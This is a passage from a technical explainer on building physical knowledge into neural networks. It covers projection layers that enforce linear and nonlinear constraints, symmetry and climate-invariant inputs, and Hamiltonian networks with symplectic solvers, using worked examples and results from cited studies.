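‖y − t‖² = ‖y − p‖² + ‖p − t‖² − 2(y − p)·(t − p) ≥ ‖y − p‖² + ‖p − t‖²

So the squared error falls by at least the square of the distance the projection moved the output. With linear equations, it falls by exactly that amount. *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) proves a related property for linear equations, that projecting two outputs never moves them further apart.

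The reduction can be very small. Suppose the tanks really hold 2 and 8 litres. The prediction (7, 5) has an error of √34, or 5.83, and the projected prediction (6, 4) has an error of √32, or 5.66. The total is now correct, but the prediction still has most of the water in the wrong tank. If a network's errors were equally likely in every direction, projecting n outputs onto m independent equations would remove a fraction m/n of the squared error on average. For four equations and 218 outputs, as in the climate emulator described earlier, that is less than 2%.

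The proof also assumes that the layer's projection and the modeller's error use the same measure of distance. If the modeller trusts the first output more and weights its squared change three times as heavily in the projection, the nearest permitted output to (7, 5) becomes (6.5, 3.5). The weighted error falls, as the proof guarantees, but the ordinary error rises from 5.83 to 6.36. Changing units has the same effect as changing weights, so a modeller whose outputs mix litres with degrees has to choose the scales deliberately.

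### When the constraint is false

Now suppose one tank has leaked and the true total is 9 litres. Every projected output still totals 10. The lines y₁ + y₂ = 9 and y₁ + y₂ = 10 are 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 apart, so every projected output is wrong by at least that much. If the network correctly predicts (2, 7), the projection changes it to (2.5, 7.5). Training on more data from leaking tanks can't remove this error, because the projection is applied to whatever the network outputs.

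Projection here increases the error if the network's own total is between 8 and 10, and reduces it if the total is outside that range. A false constraint therefore does the most harm when the network is already accurate. It can still help an inaccurate network. If the truth is (2, 7), for example, moving (7, 5) to (6, 4) reduces the error from 5.39 to 5. A soft penalty does less harm here because accurate data can outweigh it.

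If the modeller knows that at most one litre leaked, it is better to require a total between 9 and 10. The set of outputs that meet this requirement is convex and contains the truth, so the proof applies again. The layer leaves (2, 7) alone and still moves (7, 5) to (6, 4).

The same problem affects models of motion. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, by Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, warns that enforcing an incorrect constraint can do more damage than using a slightly incorrect equation of motion.

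### Layers for linear and convex constraints

For a single inequality a·y ≤ b, the projection is

p = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

which changes nothing if the output already satisfies the inequality and otherwise moves it to the boundary. *Stable and Interpretable Multi-Mode Rheological Universal Differential Equations* (2026) uses this rule in a hybrid model of how materials flow and deform, to enforce an inequality from thermodynamics.

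HardNet extends the rule to several inequalities at once, of the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where A, l and u can all depend on the input. Its formula is

output = y + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ [max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)]

HardNet's output satisfies every constraint, but it may not be the nearest point that does. The layer fixes the violated constraints without changing any quantity whose limits are already met. Suppose the tanks must hold 10 litres in total and the first tank can hold at most 8. If the prediction is (7, 5), the first tank is within its limit, so HardNet keeps the 7 and removes the 2 excess litres from the second tank. This gives (7, 3), while the nearest permitted point is (6, 4).

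As a result, the proof above does not cover HardNet. If the true output is (2, 8), HardNet's correction increases the error from 5.83 to 7.07, even though the true output satisfies both constraints. Min and Azizan keep the layer in place during training, so the network can learn to compensate for such shifts wherever it has data, but it may not do so elsewhere.

The constraint also holds only for the model, not for the system it describes. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) uses a HardNet layer in an observer, a program that estimates a system's full state from partial measurements. The layer enforces a condition that makes estimates from different starting guesses converge to each other. But the paper states this condition for the learned equations of motion, so its proof that the estimates approach the true state has to assume that those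 equations are accurate.

HardNet's formula fails when one constraint is a combination of others, which is always the case when there are more constraints than outputs. If each tank has a limit of 8 litres and the total may not exceed 10, there are three constraints on two outputs. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with a layer that checks every subset containing no more constraints than there are outputs. For each subset, the layer finds a point where those constraints hold with equality. It discards the points that violate any other constraint and keeps the remaining point closest to the network's output. The three tank constraints have six such subsets, and for an output of (7, 5) the layer again finds (6, 4).

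A second trained network can then move this point along the boundary, for example to (5, 5), which also has a total of 10. Training can therefore produce a better permitted point than the nearest one. Zhao and colleagues report no violations and a mean squared error 73% lower than that of a network with a soft penalty. But because the second network's adjustment is learned, it can move the prediction away from the truth outside the training data. The number of subsets also grows quickly, to more than a million with 20 constraints and at least 20 outputs.

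*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) computes the nearest point itself, for any convex set that is the overlap of two simpler ones. For the tanks, one simple set would contain all outputs with the right total and the other all outputs within the tanks' limits. The layer alternates between the two sets using Douglas–Rachford splitting, a standard method that also keeps the result close to the network's original output. With enough repetitions, it comes as close as desired to the true projection. In practice it stops after a fixed number, when the equations hold exactly and the inequalities nearly hold.

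Grontas and colleagues trained networks to propose solutions to optimization problems with 1,000 variables and 1,000 linear constraints. The network and its projection layer took a median of 0.0063 seconds per problem, compared with 10.2 seconds for a conventional solver. On small problems with a convex objective, the solver was faster, taking 0.0019 seconds compared with 0.0055 for the network and layer.

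Nearest-point projection can block the training signal needed to correct an output. Suppose the only constraint is that two values may total at most 10, and the true values are (5, 3). The outputs (7, 5) and (8, 6) both project to (6, 4). The network should lower both values equally, but a small change in that direction doesn't alter the projected output, so training gives no signal to make it. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) avoids this by shrinking every output toward a fixed point inside the permitted set, so that no two outputs end up in the same place. However, this layer also moves outputs that were already permitted, and it can approach the boundary but never reach it. It too lacks the guarantee that the error won't increase.

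### Nonlinear constraints

Energy conservation and many other physical constraints are nonlinear, and a nonlinear equation usually describes a curved set that is not convex. Consider a frictionless spring whose position x and speed v always satisfy x² + v² = 1, so the permitted states form a circle. If the true state is (1, 0) and the network predicts (−0.1, 0), the nearest permitted state is (−1, 0), and projection increases the error from 1.1 to 2. The proof that projection cannot increase the error fails here, even though the true state satisfies the constraint, because the circle is not convex.

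Finding the nearest point is also harder. The layer in ENFORCE replaces the curved constraint with its tangent at the current output, projects onto the tangent with the linear formula, and repeats until the violation is small enough. Starting from (2, 0), the spring's position goes from 2 to 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. If the constraint is linear in the outputs, a single step is exact. Otherwise, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann prove convergence only when the network's output is close enough to a permitted point, and outside the training data it may be far from any. In their benchmarks, the outputs met the chosen tolerance for both equations and inequalities.

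Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, also take repeated linearized steps. They found that HardNet's habit of preserving the constraints already met can leave it stuck when boundaries are curved, so they loosen it with a damping term ε:

next y = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y)

Here r(y) lists the violations, I is the identity matrix, and J holds the rates at which the constrained quantities change with the outputs. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total squared violation shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step if, among other conditions, there is enough damping and the rates do not vanish. At the centre of the spring's circle, for example, the rates are all zero, so the method cannot change the outputs.

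They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to plan ten steps around an obstacle. Each plan had 50 numbers and 80 constraints, and the layer took 500 iterations to correct it. Over 100 starting positions, the plans' objective value (lower is better) averaged 1.4% above the optimum. The largest violation of the robot's equations of motion was 0.058, so they still did not hold exactly after 500 iterations. Another method, DC3, satisfied those equations exactly, but its objective value averaged 13.6% above the optimum.

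| Layer | Constraints it accepts | How closely they hold | Work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Independent linear equations and inequalities, no more than there are outputs | Exactly | One formula |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear inequalities (two make an equation) | Exactly | Up to 2^m − 1 subsets for m constraints |
| Πnet | Convex sets | Equations exactly, inequalities to a tolerance | Repeated simple projections |
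| ENFORCE | Nonlinear equations and inequalities | To a tolerance, from a close enough start | As many linearized steps as the tolerance requires |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear equations and inequalities | To a tolerance, under stated conditions | Many linearized steps (500 in the robot test) |

The constraint can also be a differential equation. Projection would then enforce the equation in a physics-informed network, whose penalty only discourages violations. *DAE-HardNet* (2025) projects a network's outputs and their derivatives together onto such equations, but notes that solving the projection problem fully takes a lot of computation.

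### What universal approximation covers

Min and Azizan, and separately Zhao and colleagues, also prove that their layers preserve universal approximation. For any continuous function that satisfies the constraints, and any margin of error, some network with the layer attached approximates the function to within that margin. Both proofs assume that the set of inputs is compact (closed and bounded).

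The pendulum's drag shows why the region has to be bounded. If a HardNet layer forces the predicted drag to be at least zero, a ReLU network with this layer can match the true drag, 0.1v², to within 0.001 at all speeds up to 2 metres per second. A larger one can match it that closely up to 6 metres per second. No such network can do this at every speed, because its output eventually follows a straight line while the true drag keeps curving upward.

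Even inside the region, the theorem only guarantees that a suitable network exists. Training on speeds up to 2 may not find it, because the four drag laws compared earlier all fit those data and satisfy the constraint.

### A hybrid with a projection at every step

Spotorno and colleagues combine known dynamics, a learned remainder and a projection in one model. At each time step, a solver advances the state using the parallel form, f(x) + N(x). The model then projects the result onto a known constraint g(x) = 0, such as a fixed total energy, and starts the next step from the projected state. Training backpropagates the prediction error through both the projection and the solver. One version of the projection solves the full nonlinear problem, and a faster one uses a linear approximation.

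Spotorno and colleagues first tested the hybrid without the projection, on real lithium-ion batteries, because the model could solve the battery's constraints directly within each step. The network replaced one complicated term in the known voltage equations. The hybrid's average error was 0.038 volts, compared with 0.113 for a physics-informed network and 0.146 for a network that learned the whole law of motion. A version of the hybrid with only 68 parameters had an error of 0.100. All the models received raw, unscaled measurements, which the researchers acknowledge especially handicaps the two comparison models.

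They tested the projection on six simulated systems. The comparison model used the same kind of projection but had to learn the whole law of motion. The results below are for the faster version of the projection.

| System | Known part given to the hybrid | Hybrid: error | Hybrid: violation | Fully learned: error | Fully learned: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | Motion without forces | 0.0110 | 0.051 | 0.0055 | 0.0000002 |
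| Predators and prey | Each species alone | 0.0687 | 2.18 | 0.0069 | 0.0000002 |
| Two orbiting bodies | Motion without forces | 0.239 | 0.816 | 0.222 | 0.0000002 |
| Nonlinear spring | Motion without forces | 0.097 | 0.635 | 0.334 | Calculation failed |
| Robot arm | The whole law | 0.0021 | 1.95 | 0.0052 | 0.0000003 |
| Rotating rigid body | Nothing | 0.0186 | 0.500 | 0.0280 | 0.0000002 |

The hybrid was more accurate on three of the six systems, but two of those results give little evidence of the value of combining known equations with projection. For the robot arm, the hybrid was given the complete law, so the network had nothing to learn. For the rigid body, the hybrid was given no known equations, so they cannot explain its advantage. The third system was the nonlinear spring, where the comparison model's constraint calculation failed.

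The paper's text reports constraint violations of about 10⁻⁷ for both projected models, but its table shows this only for the fully learned one. The hybrid's violations range from 0.05 to 2.18. On the rigid body, the hybrid's violation was 0.495 without projection and 0.500 with it. Either the projection was not working in the hybrid or the table reports a different quantity, so these results don't confirm that the projected hybrid satisfies its constraints.

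The rigid-body test also included a soft penalty. It raised the unprojected model's average error from 0.024 to 0.090 and barely reduced the violation.

The full nonlinear projection was slow and sometimes unstable. On the mass-spring system, the fully learned model with this projection took more than 2.7 hours to train, while a physics-informed network took 5.2 seconds. On the predator-prey system, both projected models failed numerically with the full projection. Spotorno and colleagues suspect that the solver's explicit time steps and the unscaled data made the instability worse.

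## Symmetries and rescaled inputs

Besides projecting a network's outputs, a modeller can transform its inputs so that some unfamiliar cases resemble the training data. Suppose the pendulum's training data contain only swings from left to right. A network that receives the signed velocity has no data on the swings back. If it receives only the speed, and the model then sets the drag to oppose the motion, a leftward swing at 1.5 metres per second gives the network the same input as a rightward swing at that speed. A speed of 4 metres per second is still outside the training data in either direction.

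### Invariance and equivariance

A symmetry is a change, such as a rotation, that leaves the law in question the same. Write g·x for the input x after the change. A function is invariant if its output stays the same,

f(g·x) = f(x)

and equivariant if its output changes along with the input,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, so energy is invariant. The forces on its atoms turn with the molecule, so they are equivariant.

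The simplest way to build an invariant model is to compute something that the symmetry doesn't change and pass only that to the network. For rotations of the plane about the origin, this is the distance r = √(x² + y²), and the model is f(x, y) = N(r), where N is the network. The points (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−4, 3) are all at distance 5, so the network receives the same input for each and returns the same output, whatever its weights. The point (6, 8) is at distance 10, so if the training data only go out to distance 5, the network has to extrapolate there, just as it would without the symmetry.

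When the true function t has the same symmetry, the error carries over as well:

f(g·x) − t(g·x) = f(x) − t(x)

A model that is within 0.05 of the truth at one point is therefore within 0.05 at every rotation of that point. This error bound holds on inputs that can look nothing like the training data, and it requires no assumption about how fast the true function changes. But it applies only to circles on which the model is already accurate.

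It also fails if the real system lacks the symmetry. Suppose a rotation-equivariant model receives only the position and velocity of a ball at rest at the origin. Rotating the scene changes neither input, so the predicted acceleration must also stay the same under every rotation. It must therefore be zero, and the model can't predict that the ball will fall. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem in a simulation of colliding objects by making the direction of gravity an input that rotates with the scene.

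### New angles and new distances

Rocha and colleagues tested built-in rotational symmetry on an inverse-square target, 1/r². They trained an ensemble, a set of networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Each network received the exact distance r and had to learn how the target depends on it. At angles absent from the training data, the ensemble's error was 0.046, about the same as its 0.049 on inputs like those it was trained on. At new distances its error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of an ensemble without the symmetry.

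Knowing that a function depends only on distance gives no information about how it continues at larger distances. For example, if the training distances end at r = 2, a ReLU network that continues along the tangent at that point predicts 0.75 − 0.25r. At r = 4 this is −0.25, while the true value is 0.0625. Because the symmetry holds exactly, the prediction has the wrong sign at every angle.

Disagreement within the ensembles was not a reliable sign of error either. At the new distances, the disagreement among the generic networks was only 9% of their error, because they all extrapolated along similar straight lines. The invariant ensemble's disagreement was a reasonable guide to its error at new angles but not at new distances.

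### Units and scale

A change of scale can be a symmetry too. In a vacuum, the time a pendulum takes for a full swing depends on its length L and its release angle θ in a known way:

T = √(L/9.8) · h(θ)

A network that learns h from a 1-metre pendulum can predict the period of a 4-metre one. At an amplitude of 37 degrees, h is about 6.45, which gives periods of 2.06 seconds for the short pendulum and 4.12 seconds for the long one. At 90 degrees, h is about 7.42, but data that stop at 37 degrees don't determine this value, whatever the pendulum's length.

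*Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) builds scale equivariance into a sampler, a program that draws random examples from a probability distribution. This made the sampler perform better on modified versions of its training distributions but somewhat worse on the original ones. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that a sampler without this constraint learns the typical scale of its training distributions, which helps only while the scale stays the same.

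### Conservation laws in a warmer climate

Climate models are a harder test because warming is not an exact symmetry of the atmosphere, and conserving energy and mass does not solve this problem. The convection emulator from the first section, described in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019), predicted all but four of its outputs directly and calculated the last four from the conservation equations. It therefore conserved energy and mass, but it still failed in a climate 4 degrees warmer.

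In the climate it was trained on, the emulator's average error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. Enforcing conservation improved the network's predictions of the combined heating and moistening of a whole column of air. It did not consistently improve predictions of the separate parts, since their errors can cancel in the total.

The main difficulty in a warmer climate is water vapour. The maximum amount of vapour that air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature, from about 20 grams per kilogram near the surface at 25°C to 32 grams at 33°C. Air that is 80% saturated contains about 16 grams at the lower temperature and 25 grams at the higher one. If the training data stop at 25°C, the second value is outside the training range. But relative humidity, which is the amount of vapour as a percentage of the maximum, is 80% in both cases.

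Beucler and colleagues therefore replaced the amount of vapour with relative humidity in their 2020 study. They also divided the outputs by the typical flow of energy from the surface at the local temperature. Both changes much improved predictions in the warmer climate. Some errors remained because the rescaling did not account for convection reaching higher in a warmer atmosphere.

### Climate-invariant inputs

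Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) developed this into a general method in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*. They look for physical formulas that turn each input into a quantity whose distribution hardly changes as the climate warms. They fix these formulas in advance and train the network on the new quantities.

They kept relative humidity and replaced two more inputs. Instead of temperature at each height, the network receives a measure of buoyancy, which is how strongly air from near the surface would tend to keep rising if it reached that height without mixing with its surroundings. Instead of the energy that evaporation carries up from the surface, it receives that energy divided by a measure of how far the air near the surface is from saturation. The result depends mainly on wind and air density. This division works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same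 rule.

The main experiment used simulations of an ocean-covered planet. The researchers trained the networks on a climate 4 degrees colder than the reference and tested them on one 4 degrees warmer. They had ranked the formulas using only the cold and reference climates, so the warm climate was a fair test. They also tested the networks on a cold simulation with continents. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴. "Regularized" networks used a normalization layer and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

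| Model trained on the cold ocean planet | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear regression, rescaled inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Regularized network, raw inputs | 205 | 3,225 | 258 |
| Regularized network, rescaled inputs | 198 | 483 | 224 |

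A network trained directly on the warm planet had an error of 362 there. The rescaled network came within 17% of this without training on any warm data, while the raw network's error was six times as high. Using relative humidity alone accounted for most of the improvement in the warm tropics, cutting the error there by a factor of five to ten.

With raw inputs, plain linear regression was more accurate than the network in both new settings, although it was much worse in the training climate. The raw network's error in the warm climate grew as it trained on the cold one, while the rescaled network's error mostly fell, so what the rescaled network learned from cold air was also true of warm air. When the training data included both climates, the rescaled networks still did better in about 95% of comparisons.

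These results are strong evidence that the choice of inputs matters, but they don't guarantee accuracy in a new climate. A rotation leaves distance exactly unchanged, whereas warming leaves the distribution of relative humidity only roughly unchanged, and no equation lets us calculate the error in one climate from the error in the other. Rescaling can also increase the error, as it did from 247 to 312 for networks trained on the cold planet with continents and tested on the cold ocean planet.

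Choosing the formulas takes expertise and some trial and error. When Beucler and colleagues first tested the temperature formula by itself, it seemed to make generalization worse. It helped only when combined with relative humidity. *CERA* (2025), a later method for the same problem, leaves radiative heating out of its emulator because it isn't clear in advance that radiation should have the same climate-invariant inputs as moist convection.

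The tests were also offline, meaning the network received states from a finished simulation and its errors could not affect later inputs. In a running climate model, each prediction changes the next input.

### NeuralGCM under strong warming

NeuralGCM runs as a full climate model. A conventional solver calculates the large-scale motion of the atmosphere, and a network supplies the effects of smaller processes such as clouds. Its developers trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports runs of the model with a raised sea surface temperature.

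With 1 or 2 degrees of warming, NeuralGCM reproduced well-established features of climate change, including extra warming near the poles and in the upper part of the lower atmosphere. With 4 degrees, its response was very different and probably unrealistic. The simulated climate also drifted over time, by much less than the warming itself in the two milder cases but markedly at 4 degrees. The emulator in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* had similarly worked at 1 or 2 degrees and failed at 4. NeuralGCM's solver remains valid in a warmer world, but the network contributes to every step of the simulation. The developers expected a lasting remedy to need both training data from simulated warmer climates and physical formulas for processes such as radiation.

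More recent versions have done better in some respects. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI climate models trained on ERA5 data. The researchers warmed the sea surface by 2 and 4 degrees and compared the responses with those of a conventional physical model. Air near the surface should warm about as much as the sea surface over the ocean, and more over land. A newer version of NeuralGCM came fairly close to this pattern. Two models warmed without the extra warming over land, and three others warmed too little over the ocean and implausibly cooled over land.

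DLESyM, a fully learned model, also came close to the expected pattern, so this result doesn't show that the physical solver made the difference. The models also differed in how they filled in sea temperatures over land. DLESyM extends the ocean values across the continents, so its land inputs warmed too, while several others used a fixed constant. Henn and colleagues found that these choices did not fully explain the results. One of the models that cooled the land treats land much as NeuralGCM does.

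The comparison covers near-surface temperature and rainfall, so it doesn't show whether the newer NeuralGCM responds correctly higher in the atmosphere. On past trends, *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) found that NeuralGCM did as well as physics-based models or better overall, but missed the drying of the southwestern United States and parts of South America. ACE2, a fully learned model, was the best at reproducing how warming outside the tropics varies with height.

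The 2026 comparison also shows that a model can be right for a reason that may not continue to hold. ACE2 had reproduced the historical warming trend with carbon dioxide as an input. The comparison excluded carbon dioxide because it rises steadily, so a network can use it to learn when particular events happened. Without that input, a modified version called ACE2.1 failed to reproduce the trend from sea temperatures. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) notes that a physics-based model can reproduce the trend from sea temperatures even with carbon dioxide held at its pre-industrial level.

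The same paper reports that masking variables and removing the global mean helped a new version generalize to unfamiliar climates. Subtracting a mean works like a symmetry. If every temperature rises by 4 degrees, the differences from the average stay the same, so the network receives familiar values. But a model that received only those differences could not respond to uniform warming, so the average still has to enter the calculation somewhere.

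### Learning symmetry from data

Some designers of large models have decided against building in symmetry. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other molecules. Rotating a molecule doesn't alter its structure, yet the network has no built-in rotational equivariance. Brehmer and colleagues report that its designers found no benefit in equivariant architectures and instead used data augmentation, training on randomly transformed copies of the examples. The broader argument is that a large enough network can learn the symmetry from enough data, while the special operations of an equivariant network make it slower and harder to enlarge.

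Brehmer and colleagues tested this argument on simulated collisions between solid objects. They compared a standard transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. With limited data, the equivariant network was more accurate, but augmentation largely closed the gap if the standard network trained for enough passes over the data. In a second set of experiments, they used practically unlimited data and varied the amount of computation a thousandfold. The equivariant network was more accurate by a similar factor at every budget.

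That advantage may be smaller in practice, because the budgets counted theoretical arithmetic operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant network's code in particular made poor use of the hardware.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured training time as well as operations. Their networks predicted the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using 34 million training examples. The error followed a power law in the amount of computation C:

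error = F · C^(−γ)

A larger exponent γ means the error falls faster as computation grows. With exponents of 0.2 and 0.3, for example, a thousandfold increase in computation would divide the error by about 4 and 8, respectively. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found larger exponents for architectures with more elaborate equivariance, so the advantage of these architectures grew with computation. A penalty for errors on randomly rotated copies did not bring the same benefit. The architectures also differed in other ways, such as how many atoms they considered at once, so symmetry may not account for the whole difference. But within one equivariant architecture, adding more detailed geometric features also raised the exponent.

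The two studies differ on whether the advantage grows with scale, but neither supports the claim that scale removes it. AlphaFold 3 shows that a model can succeed without built-in equivariance, but not that the advantage disappears with scale. Both studies measured accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation.

Accuracy is only part of the case for building in symmetry, because a network that has learned a symmetry from examples may still violate it on the next input. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how far networks depart from equivariance. It found that model size, data and training method could matter more than architecture for learning equivariance, which supports the case for scale. But all types of network were less equivariant on test data and unfamiliar data than on training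 data. Even networks designed to be equivariant broke the symmetry to some extent, mainly through aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a grid is too coarse to represent fine detail. A built-in guarantee therefore requires every operation in the network to respect the symmetry exactly.

Augmentation is also better suited to rotation than to rescaling, because random rotations can densely cover the angles from 0 to 360 degrees, while sizes have no upper limit. If a network is trained on pendulums up to 10 metres long, adding more copies within that range gives it no data on a 100-metre pendulum. The formula T = √(L/9.8) · h(θ) has the same percentage error at 100 metres as at 1 metre, provided the release angle is the same.

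## Conserved energy and bounded motion in long simulations

When a model uses its own predictions as input, as in a climate simulation, an error too small to notice in one step can build up over thousands of steps.

Take a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x and speed v. In suitable units it follows dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x, and its energy, ½(x² + v²), stays constant. Suppose a network has learned this instead:

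dv/dt = −x + 0.01v

The energy now changes at the rate 0.01v². Over a full swing, v² averages to the energy, so the energy grows by about 1% per unit of time. After 100 units (16 swings) it is 2.7 times its correct value, and after 500 it is about 150 times. By then the weight has long since left the region that the training data cover, and the network's errors may be much larger outside that region.

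Some small errors do not grow like this. If the network had learned dv/dt = −1.01x, the quantity ½(v² + 1.01x²) would stay constant. The weight would swing about 0.5% too fast, but its swings would not get larger. A modeller can therefore prevent drift by restricting the kinds of error the network can make, without making the errors smaller.

### Learning an energy function

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, impose such a restriction by having the network learn an energy function instead of a law of motion. They use a form of mechanics that William Hamilton developed in the nineteenth century. The state consists of a position q and a momentum p (mass times speed), and a function H(q, p), the Hamiltonian, usually gives the total energy. The motion then follows from H:

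dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For the pendulum, H = ½p² + 9.8(1 − cos q). Hamilton's equations then give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −9.8 sin q, which is the pendulum's equation of motion without drag.

A Hamiltonian neural network takes q and p and returns a single number, H. The program differentiates H with respect to q and p to predict their rates of change, and training brings these predictions close to the measured rates.

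The chain rule shows why the model conserves H:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

Geometrically, the gradient of H, (∂H/∂q, ∂H/∂p), points in the direction in which H rises fastest. The motion, (∂H/∂p, −∂H/∂q), is the same vector turned through 90 degrees, so the state moves along a contour line, where H is constant. The two terms cancel for any smooth function H, so H stays constant for any weights and at any distance from the training data.

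However, the conserved quantity is the network's own H, not the true energy. Suppose the spring's true energy is ½p² + ½q² and the network has learned ½p² + 0.55q². If the weight starts at rest at q = 1, the learned energy stays at 0.55. When the weight passes the middle, all of this energy is in the ½p² term, so the true energy of the predicted state is 0.55 instead of 0.5. The true energy rises and falls by 10% in every swing but does not drift. The predicted swings are also about 5% too fast.

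Far from the data, the error can be much larger. Greydanus and colleagues used tanh units, and a tanh network levels off at large inputs in almost every direction. Where H is flat, its gradient is zero, so the model predicts that a very fast weight hardly moves, while conserving H perfectly. *Learning Hamiltonians of constrained mechanical systems* (2022) warns that there is no reason to expect a learned Hamiltonian to be accurate outside the region the training trajectories covered.

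### What the solver conserves

The proof above applies to continuous motion, but a computer advances the state in steps. The simplest solver, Euler's method, calculates both rates of change from the old state. With a step of 0.1, it takes the spring from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1), which raises x² + v² from 1 to 1.01. Each further step also raises the energy by 1%, so after 100 steps it is 2.7 times its correct value, even though the equation is exactly right.

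A small change prevents this. The solver updates v first and then uses the new v to update x. Multiplying out one step shows that this method exactly conserves

x² + v² − 0.1xv

From the same starting point, x² + v² then stays between 0.95 and 1.05 however long the simulation runs, apart from rounding errors. Such solvers are called symplectic. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) explains that a symplectic solver closely follows the exact motion of a slightly modified Hamiltonian, which here includes the extra term. With other solvers, according to *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (2021), the energy error generally grows in proportion to time. A simulation conserves even the learned energy only approximately. Rocha and colleagues describe energy conservation in Hamiltonian networks as exact, which is true of the network's equations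 but not of the simulation.

The solver also affects what the network learns. If training runs through the symplectic solver with a step of 0.1, the best fit to the spring is roughly ½(x² + v²) + 0.05xv instead of the true energy, because the 0.05xv term cancels the solver's distortion. *Deep Hamiltonian networks based on symplectic integrators* (2020) proves that a target that fits the data perfectly exists for symplectic solvers, while other solvers don't guarantee one. A modeller who wants the true energy can correct for the distortion after training.

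### The original experiments

Greydanus and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary network of the same size that predicted the rates of change directly. For the spring and the simulated pendulum, they trained both on 25 noisy trajectories of 30 observations each. They simulated the motion with a very accurate, non-symplectic solver and measured how far the total energy strayed from its true value. The values below are mean squared errors in thousandths.

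| Task | Test loss: ordinary | Test loss: Hamiltonian | Energy error: ordinary | Energy error: Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Simulated pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Pendulum seen in images | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

On the spring, the two networks had nearly the same test loss, which measures error in single predictions, but their energy errors differed by a factor of more than 400. Accuracy on single steps is therefore a poor predictor of how a long simulation will behave.

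Better energy conservation did not always mean better predictions of the motion. In another test, with three orbiting bodies, the Hamiltonian network's energy error was 0.042, compared with 110 for the ordinary network. Yet its test loss was no better, and neither network predicted the motion accurately.

On the real pendulum, the Hamiltonian network's test loss was almost three times as high as the ordinary network's. A model that conserves energy can't reproduce friction, which Greydanus and colleagues call a fundamental limitation. They suggest modelling friction separately, which the learned drag term from the first section could do.

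Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, found that most of the improvement came from building in the rule that velocity is the rate of change of position, rather than from conserving energy. A model with this rule built in has to learn only the acceleration, whereas an ordinary network has to learn the rule as well. Their models, which kept the rule but did not strictly conserve energy, matched or beat Hamiltonian networks on systems that conserve energy and did far better on systems that don't, including simulated robots that touch the ground.

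Two papers from 2026 test Hamiltonian networks outside their training range. One of them, *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, tests them at higher energies. In one test, it multiplied the starting states by 1.5, which put 9 of the 30 above the highest training energy. The errors of earlier methods rose, including those of a standard Hamiltonian network, while the paper's own method, which builds the energy from local parts, kept its error low. It also did well on a chain of connected masses where the links shared the same learned functions. All the Hamiltonian models conserved their learned energy, so their accuracy depended on how accurate that energy was at the new states.

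*Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks* (2026) trained several models at values of a control setting where the motion was mostly regular, then tested them at higher values, where chaos emerges. Every model was Hamiltonian by construction, but their predictions differed. Energy conservation alone did not determine the predictions, which depended mainly on how each model extended its energy function to the new settings.

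### Chaos without runaway growth

Weather and turbulent flows gain energy from outside and lose it to friction, so a Hamiltonian network doesn't suit them. They are also chaotic, which means that tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially:

difference at time t ≈ e^(λt) · (difference at the start)

The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If λ = 1, an initial error of one millionth reaches 1 after about 14 units of time. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only about 7 units. Even a perfect model therefore can't predict the exact state far ahead.

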